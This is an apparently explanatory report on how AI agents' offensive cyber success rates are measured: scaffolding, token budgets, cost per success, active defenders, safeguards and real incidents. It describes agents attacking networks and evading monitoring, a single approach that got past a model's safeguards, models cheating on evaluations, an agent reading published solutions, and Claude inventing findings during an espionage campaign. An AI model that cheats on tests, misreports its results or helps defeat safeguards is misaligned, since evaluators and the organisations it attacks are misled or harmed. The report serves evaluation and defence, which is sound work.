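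A difficulty label can also go out of date for human attackers. In RAND's research, novices and technical users found the harder capture-the-flag tasks very difficult in 2025, even with eight hours and chatbots from August of that year. With 2026 agents, people without cyber expertise could solve all of them. A label such as "expert" describes the skill a person needs without such an agent, so it no longer shows who can carry out the task.

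### Does human time predict what agents find hard?

The main objection to time horizons is that the time a person needs for a task poorly predicts whether an agent will succeed at it. AISI accepts much of this, saying that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard. It also reports that newer models do better on average but worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, which a single time horizon can't show.

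AISI's results suggest that the problem is serious for the strongest models. With 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the tasks of eight hours or more, yet AISI estimated the best 80% horizon at that budget to be about two hours. If that estimate covers the same models and tasks, the models must have failed more often on some shorter tasks than on the longest ones. A curve in which success always falls as human time rises can't fit that pattern. But there were only six long tasks, and AISI may have happened to pick ones that suit models unusually well.

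AISI replies that human times, though imperfect, measure difficulty more objectively than the alternatives. That is a fair point about tiers based on years of experience, because a tester can time a person but has to guess how much experience a task requires. The argument is weaker for the longest tasks, where AISI has only a few human timings. It also doesn't fully answer the objection, because even perfectly measured human times could be a poor guide to how hard tasks are for models.

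Token use is better evidence that the time a task takes a human reflects something about the work an agent has to do. AISI found that, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose with human time, although with a lot of variation. But the comparison includes only tasks that at least one agent solved, so it doesn't show whether human time predicts which tasks agents can't solve at all.

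## How scaffolding and budget change the rate

Even when the model and the tasks stay the same, the success rate depends on the software around the model (the scaffold) and on how many tokens the agent may use. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 simulated networks. The model succeeded on 3 networks with a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, and on 37 with an elaborate scaffold.

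### What counts as scaffolding

People use "scaffolding" for at least six different things. Some only let a model use abilities it already has, while others do part of the attack. A rough test for telling them apart is whether a component contains knowledge about attacking that the model would otherwise have to supply.

| Component | What it adds | Draws out ability or does part of the task? |
|---|---|---|
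| Action loop | Lets the model act and read the results | Draws out ability |
| Tools | Ways to act, such as a command line or a browser | Draws out ability, unless the tool contains ready-made attacks |
| Memory | A record of what the agent has done and found | Draws out ability, unless it contains lessons from earlier tasks |
| Helper agents | More copies of the model, with separate roles | Mostly draws out ability, but uses more tokens |
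| Translation layer | Turns an intention, such as moving to another server, into working commands | Does part of the task |
| Hints and expert plans | Knowledge about the target or the steps | Does part of the task |

Scaffolding can be a very simple action loop, like the 91-line agent built by Fang and colleagues. At the other extreme, it can include hints and plans, which were the main difference between the three modes in the Canadian study.

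Memory is harder to classify. An agent's record of its own run can quickly fill with irrelevant text. In one of Singer and colleagues' runs with a plain command line, the record reached 54,000 tokens after 108 commands, and a single command had added more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Summarizing the record helps the model keep track without adding new information. But memory can also carry information from one task to the next. Shaikh's FORGE stores what it learns about each software package, and 536 of the 841 CVEs in the collection it draws on share a package with at least one other. An agent could do better on one CVE because of what the system learned from an earlier one.

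When a system uses helper agents, one reported attempt can include several tries. If three copies of a model try the same task and the system keeps the best result, the published "per-attempt" rate is a best-of-three rate.

### Incalmo and MHBench

Singer and colleagues built both the Incalmo scaffold and the MHBench benchmark. MHBench has 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines each, with known vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes but no defenders. The goal is to steal data in 10 of the networks and to take full control of key machines in the other 30. An agent succeeds on a network if it steals any of the target data or takes full control of any key machine in at least one of five attempts, each limited to 75 minutes.

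In Incalmo, the model chooses among five high-level tasks: scanning a network, moving laterally, escalating privileges, finding information and taking data out. Ordinary programs carry them out. When the model chooses to move to a server, for example, a program looks for a route, selects a matching exploit from a library and runs it. Other software keeps a structured record of the network, works out possible attack paths and manages the machines already taken over.

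| Result with Claude Sonnet 4 | Command line | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in five attempts | 3 of 40 networks | 37 of 40 |
| At least one asset in every attempt | 0 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| At least half of the assets, over all attempts | 0 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| All of the assets, over all attempts | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Both columns use the same model, so the difference comes from the scaffold. The researchers then tested which parts of Incalmo mattered by changing them on smaller sets of networks.

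When ten models were given 19 predefined low-level actions instead of the five high-level tasks, none succeeded on any of ten networks. But Sonnet 4 had succeeded on two of the same networks with a command line, so this result doesn't show that the high-level tasks account for the whole improvement. The fixed list of actions may have stopped the models from improvising.

In another test, the models kept the high-level tasks but could no longer consult the network record or the attack paths. They succeeded on one to five fewer networks out of ten, depending on the model. The programs that carried out the tasks could still use both, so this test probably understates how much the record and paths helped.

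The researchers also replaced the programs with agents built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system failed on all three test networks when all five programs were replaced, but succeeded on all three when only the lateral-movement program was. The researchers say the language-model agents showed promise at four of the five tasks, but leave out finding information, which includes searching for credentials. That would fit the trouble agents had with credentials in the Canadian study, but the test covered only three networks and limited each agent to ten interactions per task.

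With the full scaffold, the choice of model mattered much less. Ten models, some small and cheap, each succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. The scaffold supplies much of the skill that would otherwise separate the models, so small ones do nearly as well as large ones and the test is a poor way to compare them.

Mamun and colleagues object that such a layer hides how agents fail in practice. Because the layer handles the low-level work, the test can't show whether the model could have corrected a badly formed command or recovered from an unexpected error, and these problems are major causes of failure for agents working alone. They therefore required their own agents to issue raw commands.

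Singer and colleagues argue that human experts also think in high-level tasks and rely on established tools to carry them out, which is a good defence of Incalmo as a system. Its code is public, so anyone can combine it with a model. The 37 successes are a reasonable guide to what the combination can do on networks like these, but a poor guide to Sonnet 4's own skill at lateral movement, since the model never had to write or repair an exploit. The same team built the networks and the exploit library, and the score could be much lower on networks with flaws that the library doesn't cover.

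Planning failures still occur with the layer. The three networks where Incalmo failed required scans from both outside and inside, and the model did not seem to account for the possibility that a scan from a different place could give different results.

A result on MHBench means little unless you know the scaffold and time limit used. In 2026, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compared two models on eight MHBench scenarios in 60-minute sessions, and only Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain an attack.

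### HPTSA, a planner with specialist helpers

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early result for helper agents. In its system, HPTSA, one agent explores a website and decides what to attack. A second agent manages six helpers, most of them specialists in one type of web flaw. Each helper has its own tools and instructions, and five or six documents that the researchers collected for it.

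Researchers tested HPTSA with GPT-4 on 14 web vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended. The agents received no description of the flaws. HPTSA succeeded in 18% of attempts and exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts. The researchers report that HPTSA did up to 4.3 times as well as a single GPT-4 agent, but that figure is for single attempts. Within five attempts, HPTSA exploited 2.0 times as many flaws as the single agent.

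The counts are small. The published figures match 13 successes for HPTSA and 3 for the single agent in 70 attempts, five at each of 14 flaws. Two more successes for the single agent would have reduced the ratio between them from 4.3 to 2.6.

The two systems also didn't do the same amount of work per attempt. In one published example, an HPTSA attempt included three runs by one specialist, three by another and a call to a third. The first specialist exploited the listed flaw only on its third run. Part of HPTSA's advantage may therefore come from retries within an attempt.

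The team structure seemed to matter. When the researchers called specialists at random instead of letting the planner and manager choose, the success rate per attempt fell by a factor of 13, apparently to one success in 70. Removing either the specialists or the documents cut the full system's rate by about half. The documents added human knowledge about types of flaw, so HPTSA's results did not depend only on what GPT-4 already knew.

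HPTSA did not make up for a weaker model. Two open-weight models exploited no vulnerabilities with it, partly because they refused more often and kept repeating the same mistakes. Small models did well with Incalmo, which used ordinary programs to carry out the attacks, whereas HPTSA's helpers ran on the same model as its planner.

### Do stronger models still gain from elaborate scaffolds?

*Cochise* (2026) reports that researchers have gradually replaced complex scaffolds with simpler ones as models have improved, although a translation layer can still help smaller models. Controlled tests from 2026 mostly agree, but they show that the effect of scaffolding depends on whether a test measures how many tasks an agent can solve or how reliably it solves them.

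Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, compared several agent designs on 30 web-based capture-the-flag tasks with no official public solutions. They started with a single agent, then added an evaluator that could reject a proposed action, and finally a planner. Their own agents attempted each task three times, with a limit of 50 steps. For comparison, they ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, once on each task.

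| Model and scaffold | Tasks solved at least once | Successful runs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, single agent | 9 of 30 | – | $1.43 |
| GPT-5, single agent | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5, with evaluator | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | $0.64 |
| GPT-5, with planner and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | $0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | $1.26 |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 more than doubled the number of tasks solved. The extra agents didn't help GPT-5 solve any more tasks, but they raised its share of successful runs from 50% to 59%, though eight more successes in 90 runs could easily be chance. They also lowered the cost by a fairly large amount, partly because an agent with a plan gave up earlier when the plan wasn't working, while the single agent kept trying plausible but irrelevant ideas.

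The four scores of 19 aren't equivalent because the GPT-5 agents had three attempts at each task and Claude Code had one. Claude Code's success rate per attempt was therefore 63%, the highest in the table. It also used a different model, so the comparison can't show whether the model or the scaffold accounts for the higher rate.

David and Gervais (2026) controlled more of the conditions in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*. They tested five agent designs on 20 small programs, each with one flaw, using the same prompts, tools and limit per run. Each design ran with three models, with and without the program's source code, making 600 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent named the right type of flaw and an automated check confirmed the exploit or its effect.

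A single agent succeeded in 50.8% of runs. Running three independent copies and counting a success if any of them succeeded raised the rate to 64.2%, but cost about three times as much per run. A design with a central planner succeeded in 36.7% of runs because it pursued the planner's first guess and couldn't try another, while the single agent could work through a list of guesses. Adding a planner can therefore make an agent worse if the design also prevents it from recovering from a mistake.

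Access to the source code raised the average success rate from 32.7% to 67.0%, a larger gain than came from adding agents. Three copies of the agent beat a single one by 20 percentage points without the source code and by about 7 points with it. Extra attempts probably help more when the agent has to guess where the flaw is.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) also found that most single-agent systems did about as well as the best multi-agent ones on easy challenges.

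On short tasks, a strong model with a simple scaffold can already do most of what it can do with an elaborate one. This is less certain for long network attacks, where an agent has far more to remember and more chances to lose track of its plan. None of these comparisons tested long attacks with the strongest models of 2026.

### What happens between 10 and 100 million tokens

Token budgets look large partly because agents read far more than they write. Before each action, a scaffold typically sends the model the record of the run so far, and all of that text counts toward the budget. With a record of 100,000 tokens, a budget of 50 million lasts for about 500 actions. When the record gets too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold can replace the older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Without compaction, an agent may be unable to use a large budget.

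AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, examined how budget affects success rates. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds of the action loop. Models released in November 2025 kept improving at budgets where older ones had gained little. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so those tasks would have seemed too hard in a test capped at 10 million.

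Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles 4.6 times between those two figures, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 points after that another 100 million.

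For The Last Ones, AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens used. A run of 100 million tokens therefore also shows how far the agent would get with a budget of 10 million, provided the smaller budget wouldn't change its behavior.

Agents begin to complete whole attacks as the budget rises from 10 to 100 million tokens. According to AISI, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. With a cap of 10 million, Claude Mythos Preview's completion rate would have been 0% in both of AISI's tests, instead of 30% and 60%. Splitting 100 million tokens into ten attempts would not have helped, because each attempt would have been too short to finish.

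McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, so even that budget did not show their limits. The exceptions were the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview. The researchers think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

However, "still improving" could mean very little progress. A model counted as improving if, between half the budget and the full budget, it gained at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On a 32-step attack, one percentage point is about a third of a step.

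A larger budget also doesn't help with every kind of task. On one software engineering benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the budget, from about 16 to 30 million tokens, and gained only 0.3 percentage points. AISI suggests that agents gain most where they can check their own work, for example by testing an exploit. An agent attacking a network can often check its work.

The agents in AISI's cyber tests also learned whether they had completed the task, which can affect their scores. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests outside cybersecurity, letting models submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. A test that accepts only the first answer is therefore stricter than one that has the same token budget but lets the agent keep trying.

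### Why a fixed cap can understate a model

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task keeps its time horizons comparable over time, but it affects some tasks and models more than others. AISI finds that the minimum number of tokens needed to solve a task grows roughly with the time a person takes, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so the longest tasks are the first to exceed the limit. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so a low limit can understate their lead over older ones. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

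Equal token budgets can also cost very different amounts, as they did on The Last Ones. Other testers limit steps or time instead. Bouchari and colleagues allowed 50 steps, and Singer and colleagues allowed 75 minutes. These limits can't be reliably converted into one another, and a time limit also penalises a model that runs on slow servers.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate as a curve over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. The high end of the curve shows what a well-funded attacker could do, and the low end shows what almost anyone could afford to do.

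### Cost per success

Irregular has proposed combining the price of an attempt and its chance of success into one figure. The cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, or:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ per-attempt success rate

If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 30% of the time, an attacker would need an average of 3.3 attempts per success, at a cost of about $167 ($50 ÷ 0.30). There is still a 12% chance that six attempts, costing $300 in total, would all fail.

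The cost per attempt has to include failed runs, which often cost more than successful ones because they continue until the budget is gone. If a success costs $15 and a failure costs $65, the average attempt at a 30% success rate costs $50, so each success costs about $167 ($50 ÷ 0.30). Counting only the cost of successful runs would give $50 per success ($15 ÷ 0.30), less than a third of the true figure.

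Using the formula to forecast the cost for one target assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose the 30% is an average over ten networks, and the agent always succeeds on three of them and always fails on the other seven. The cost per success across the whole test is still $167, but an attacker would pay $50 per success on the three easy networks and would never succeed on the others, whatever they spent.

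David and Gervais's results show that real attempts can be far from independent. If every run by the single agent had an independent 50.8% chance of success, at least one of three copies would succeed 88% of the time. The actual rate was 64.2%, most likely because the copies tended to fail on the same programs. The three-copy design succeeded most often, but each success cost $0.143, compared with $0.058 for the single agent.

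Cost per success also changes with the budget. With a very small budget, hardly any attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. As the budget grows, the cost falls because more attempts succeed, then eventually rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this dip on their harder tasks. AISI recommends looking for it to avoid wasting money, but the success rate can keep rising at larger budgets, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may have to spend more.

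These cost figures normally cover only the model. Singer and colleagues put the model costs of an Incalmo attempt at no more than $15, which excludes the cost of writing Incalmo's roughly 8,000 lines of code. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on Zero Energy also covers only tokens, but it is close to a cost per success because every run succeeded.

### What a report must disclose

A success rate describes the whole system unless the report also shows how much of it comes from the model. Readers need two comparisons for this: the same model with a simpler scaffold, and different models with the same scaffold. Singer and colleagues provide both, which is why their results show so clearly that Incalmo matters more than the choice of model. To support such a comparison, a report should state:

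- the exact version of the model, its reasoning settings, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the full scaffold, preferably as published code, including every prompt, tool and document;
- any exploits, plans, hints or lessons from earlier tasks that the scaffold contains, and who wrote them;
- all limits on tokens, steps, time and money, and whether success was still rising when the agent reached them;
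- how many attempts the agent made, counting parallel copies and retries inside an attempt;
- whether the agent learned that an answer was wrong and could try again;
- the average cost of an attempt, with failures included.

*SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, follows part of this practice. It lists every result by model and scaffold, and states the time limit, computing resources and number of attempts (one per task).

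A scaffold may also suit some models better than others. *DCAS* (2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, found that every model it had specially trained did worse on at least one scaffold that the model had not trained with. It recommends reporting a score from at least one such scaffold.

Commercial scaffolds are a further problem because their makers keep changing them. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a general benchmark for agents, avoids them for this reason and runs every model with the same published code. Testers who do use one should record its version along with the model's, or nobody will be able to repeat the test after the next update.

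## What the tests leave out of a real attack

A test makes an attack easier in some ways than it would be against a real organisation, and harder in others. The table sorts common test conditions by their usual effect on the success rate.

| Test condition | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The target has a known weakness | Raises it | No attempt is hopeless from the start |
| The testers supply a foothold | Raises it | The agent skips the stage of getting in |
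| Nobody responds to alerts | Raises it | The agent can work until its budget runs out |
| Being noticed costs nothing | Raises it | The agent can repeat conspicuous actions |
| The model's safeguards are off | Raises it | The model rarely refuses |
| No person helps the agent | Lowers it | A real attacker could correct the agent's mistakes |
| Token cap or plain scaffold | Lowers it | A real attacker could spend more or build better tools |
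| No internet access | Usually lowers it | The agent can't look up new vulnerabilities |
| Faulty task or test system | Usually lowers it | Some failures have nothing to do with the agent |

Nobody has measured all these effects on one network, so readers can't correct a published rate by adding them up. There is evidence on the size of some of them, mostly from small tests.

### Attackers against active defenders

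*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* measured how well an attacking agent does when a second agent defends the network. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6. In the first set of tests, it had 60 minutes to collect flags on two MHBench networks. The defender ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Separate defender on every machine | One defender in charge of all machines |
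|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on one machine made little difference, because the attacker could usually go through another machine with the same flaw. Defenders that covered the whole network stopped the attacker completely, whichever model they used. Without opposition, the attacker took 22 to 29 minutes to collect its first flag, while the defenders on the smaller network finished their initial hardening within 15 minutes.

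On the larger network, however, the defenders blocked connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. A real company can rarely do that, since its customers and staff need the servers. The zeros in that row show that an agent can shut an attacker out quickly, but not that it can do so while the business keeps running.

The second set of tests used two professional training exercises with no time limit. The defender had a map of the network, administrator credentials and access to the monitoring system, as well as its 30-minute head start. In the first exercise, a simulated company, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about four hours when nobody opposed it. Against a defender running on Opus 4.6, it took over six machines in about 12 hours but still gained control of the domain, partly by finding the defender's new passwords in the monitoring system's records.

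The fall from 11 machines to six is weak evidence that the defender helped. The attacker took over 11 machines in one undefended session but only six in the other, after some workstations crashed. The longer attack time is stronger evidence, though it also comes from a single defended session.

With alias2-mini as the defender, the attacker again took over 11 machines, in just under five hours. This defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. But it didn't change the domain's passwords, and four hours into the session it locked itself out of its own machine.

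In the second exercise, a military scenario with two organisations, the attacker took over no machines against either defender. Opus 4.6 detected the attack in 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The other defender, alias2-mini, put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, so the researchers credit its result mainly to protections that were already in place. Without a defender, the attacker had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over this network, while the defended sessions ended after five to seven hours. The shorter sessions don't fully explain why it took over no machines, though, because it had taken over three in the first four hours of the undefended run.

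The paper reports that defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. The upper figure probably comes from the company exercise, since six is 55% of 11. The range covers only the better defences the researchers tried. In the paper's worse results, the attacker still collected 60% to 70% of the flags when only one machine had a defender, and took control of 85% of the machines in the company exercise against alias2-mini.

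Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI tools for defence. The company's promotional article, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, repeats the range and recommends alias2-mini to defence ministries. It says that a defender left default passwords on the monitoring system, but doesn't mention that alias2-mini lost 11 of 13 machines. The paper itself reports that loss, so its data are more useful than the headline figure. Independent testers would still need to repeat the sessions many times to measure the effect reliably.

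The researchers also argue that tests with defenders will stay difficult for longer, because attackers and defenders both improve as models do. But this makes scores harder to compare over time. If both sides improve equally, the attacker's success rate may stay at 30% for years while its ability grows greatly. Testers could avoid this problem by also running each new attacker against the same unchanged defender.

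### A test on AISI's own cloud platform

The monitoring in simulated networks is also simulated, and may be better or worse than what organisations really use. AISI engineers had a more realistic set-up when they looked for mistakes in their own cloud platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* explains that they worked on a staging copy, a separate version of the platform with no real data or users. The copy's defences and detection systems exactly matched those of the live platform, and the findings applied equally to both.

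The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. The model that found the five-step route to other users' data used less than £150 in tokens, and the whole two-week project cost less than £1,000. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

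This is some of the best evidence that agents can succeed outside purpose-built tests, because nobody had planted the flaw or known about it. It also suggests that some organisations would not notice such an attack if they relied on basic alerts. But AISI doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. It also doesn't report whether a security team could have used the advanced system's alerts to stop the agent in time.

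The engineers also asked models to review the platform's source code, which produced the most reports of serious flaws. An experienced engineer found that many of the reported flaws were less serious than claimed or could not be exploited, and sorting the reports took more human time than any other method. Real attackers have to find out for themselves which attacks work, whereas in a benchmark a program or judge decides that. Each wrong guess wastes the attackers' time and might set off an alert.

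### Planted flaws and supplied footholds

A target with a planted flaw may be much easier to attack than a real product. The American consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on both, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Models scored close to the maximum against a planted flaw. All nine models scored zero against a genuine flaw they had not seen before in a large software library, although one analysed the vulnerable component correctly.

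That comparison appears to involve one flaw of each kind, so the genuine one may have been harder. Agents can sometimes succeed without planted flaws. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on the challenges labelled Easy, though it solved none of those labelled Elite. The Astra models also solved Zero Energy without a planted route. Success rates on planted flaws alone can't show how often agents succeed without them.

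How much the foothold matters depends on how hard it is to get one. If an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts from inside a network but gets inside only 10% of the time, it will complete 9% of attacks that start from outside. But attackers can buy stolen passwords, and their success rate would then be much closer to 90%.

According to National Cyber Security Centre figures reported in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations started with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or exploitation of a remote service. Phishing means tricking people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files, so a range without real users can't measure how often an agent would succeed at it.

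### Safeguards and refusals

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with attacks, and they use classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model writes. AISI normally has the developers' cyber classifiers turned off during its tests because it wants to measure the most a model can do. It notes that the models aren't available to the public this way.

A success rate measured with the model's safeguards turned off overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. But turning them off is the right choice for estimating how much damage the model could do if its safeguards failed, because a test with them on would give too low a figure.

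In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests that tried to get round its safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. These rates don't show how much less often an attack using Astra would succeed, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request, and a wording that works once may keep working. Digital Watch reports that AISI's experts found a single approach that worked on GPT-5.5 for every malicious request in OpenAI's set. On the other hand, a refusal rate leaves out the effect of account monitoring, which could end an attack halfway through.

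Refusals also vary with the set-up. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for cybersecurity carried out the same task. A low score could therefore reflect the wording or configuration the testers chose, and another user might get a very different result from the same model.

### Conditions that lower the rate

Token caps and plain scaffolds can make agents fail tasks they could otherwise complete, and these effects have been measured better than most. The effect of internet access is less clear, because an agent can use it to find published solutions as well as new vulnerabilities. AISI normally allows internet access in cyber tests but turned it off for Zero Energy. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one agent collected 19 of 27 flags in a public training lab, but the researchers could verify only 14 after they found that it had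 read published solutions.

Faulty tasks and unreliable systems can cause failures that don't reflect the agent's ability. In the same public lab, the researchers ran a single agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 ten times. Eight runs ended early because of lost connections and software faults, and none of these collected more than one flag. The best run collected eight flags. An average over all ten runs would mostly have measured the reliability of the equipment. But excluding every run that ends early can also mislead, because an agent can cause a crash itself.

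AISI also found that a configuration mistake had made one of its cyber tasks impossible to solve. In a suite of 20 tasks, one impossible task would limit a perfect agent to a success rate of 95%. Testers may not notice such a mistake while agents are failing many other tasks.

Rule-breaking, by contrast, can inflate scores if testers don't catch it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that all five models it analysed attempted prohibited shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that they did so in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

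### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading of Zero Energy

The National Cyber Security Centre knows how well British organisations protect themselves, which most readers of a test result do not. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) to accompany AISI's results. According to Help Net Security, he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

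Haigh based this judgement on the security practices the centre commonly finds. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His argument is reasonable, but the centre gives no number, so "some share" could mean 2% of networks or half of them. The router error also makes Zero Energy weaker evidence about attacks that begin outside.

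He also said that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. In a passage that Mathur quotes, AISI similarly says that a real attacker would still have to gain initial access and "avoid or outpace" anyone monitoring the network.

The run times show roughly how fast a security team would need to be. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that removed the agent within five hours would have stopped all 12 runs. A team that took 16 hours would have been too late for at least half of them, because the median was 15.4 hours. Diario TI reports that Haigh says such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time.

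This calculation assumes that the agent would behave the same way if a team were looking for it. It might act more quietly, which could take longer, or hurry and make more noise. In Irregular's narrow challenges, GPT-6 Astra was weakest at evasion and barely better at it than the previous model. That is a reason to doubt that success on an unwatched network would carry over to a well-watched one, though a team that checks its alerts only on weekday mornings might do little to stop the agent.

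The effect of safeguards may also be temporary. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to six months, so Haigh expects open-weight models with capabilities similar to Astra's to appear during 2027. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can try to remove its safeguards, and no developer monitors their use. Once such models appear, results with safeguards off would be a closer guide to what attackers can use.

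### Real attacks

Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign is one of the most detailed public accounts of a real AI-driven attack. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign.

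The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work the AI did, not a success rate. People chose the targets and decided when to move from one stage to the next, and those decisions may have mattered far more than their share of the work suggests. An agent on one of AISI's ranges has to decide by itself when to move on. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, so its Zero Energy results don't cover the combination of people and AI that GTG-1002 used. People and AI together could succeed on networks where an agent alone would fail.

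Claude also often overstated its findings during the campaign and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The agents in the Canadian study had similar trouble. AISI's description of how the Astra models tested their ideas on Zero Energy suggests that later models may make fewer of these mistakes, but nobody has published a comparable account of a real attack with those models.

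Officials said that several attacks in late 2026 involved AI, but gave few details. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline a week later. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks targeted the Canadian government and the European Commission.

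"AI-enabled" could mean that a chatbot wrote a convincing email, that a model found a vulnerability, or that an agent carried out most of the intrusion. Neither news report explains which happened. The cases show that attackers who use AI can do serious harm to well-known institutions, but they can't confirm or contradict a success rate for autonomous agents.

### Why incidents don't produce a success rate

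Calculating a success rate requires a count of failures, which hardly anyone has for real attacks. A target may record a failed attack as a few blocked connections, with no sign that an AI system was behind them. The attackers know how often they failed but have no reason to publish it. Successful attacks can also go uncounted, since a victim may not notice the intrusion or may keep it quiet.

National statistics don't solve this problem. ITPro reports that the National Cyber Security Centre received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026. It had to help with 337 of them, 80 of which were nationally significant. Those 337 are the 18% of reported attacks that needed the centre's support, which isn't the same as the share that succeeded. The centre's warning service also told 8,500 organisations that they might have been compromised, more than four times the number of reports.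 Some of those warnings may have been false alarms, but the difference suggests that the official count misses many incidents.

The number of AI-assisted attacks could also rise while the success rate falls. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts in one year and succeed in 10. If AI makes attempts so cheap that they make 10,000 the next year and succeed in 200, the success rate drops from 10% to 2%, but there are 20 times as many victims. The number of victims may matter more to a government planning its defences.

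The GTG-1002 campaign comes closest to having a known number of attempts, because Anthropic could see the group's activity on Anthropic's platform, including failures. If the small number of successes was four, for example, the success rate against the 30 targets would be about 13%. That rate would still be for people and AI working together against targets they had picked. Anthropic also banned the group's accounts as it found them, which may have cut some attacks short. Other developers could publish similar counts of attempted and successful intrusions, but they can't see what attackers do with open-weight models run on the attackers' own machines.
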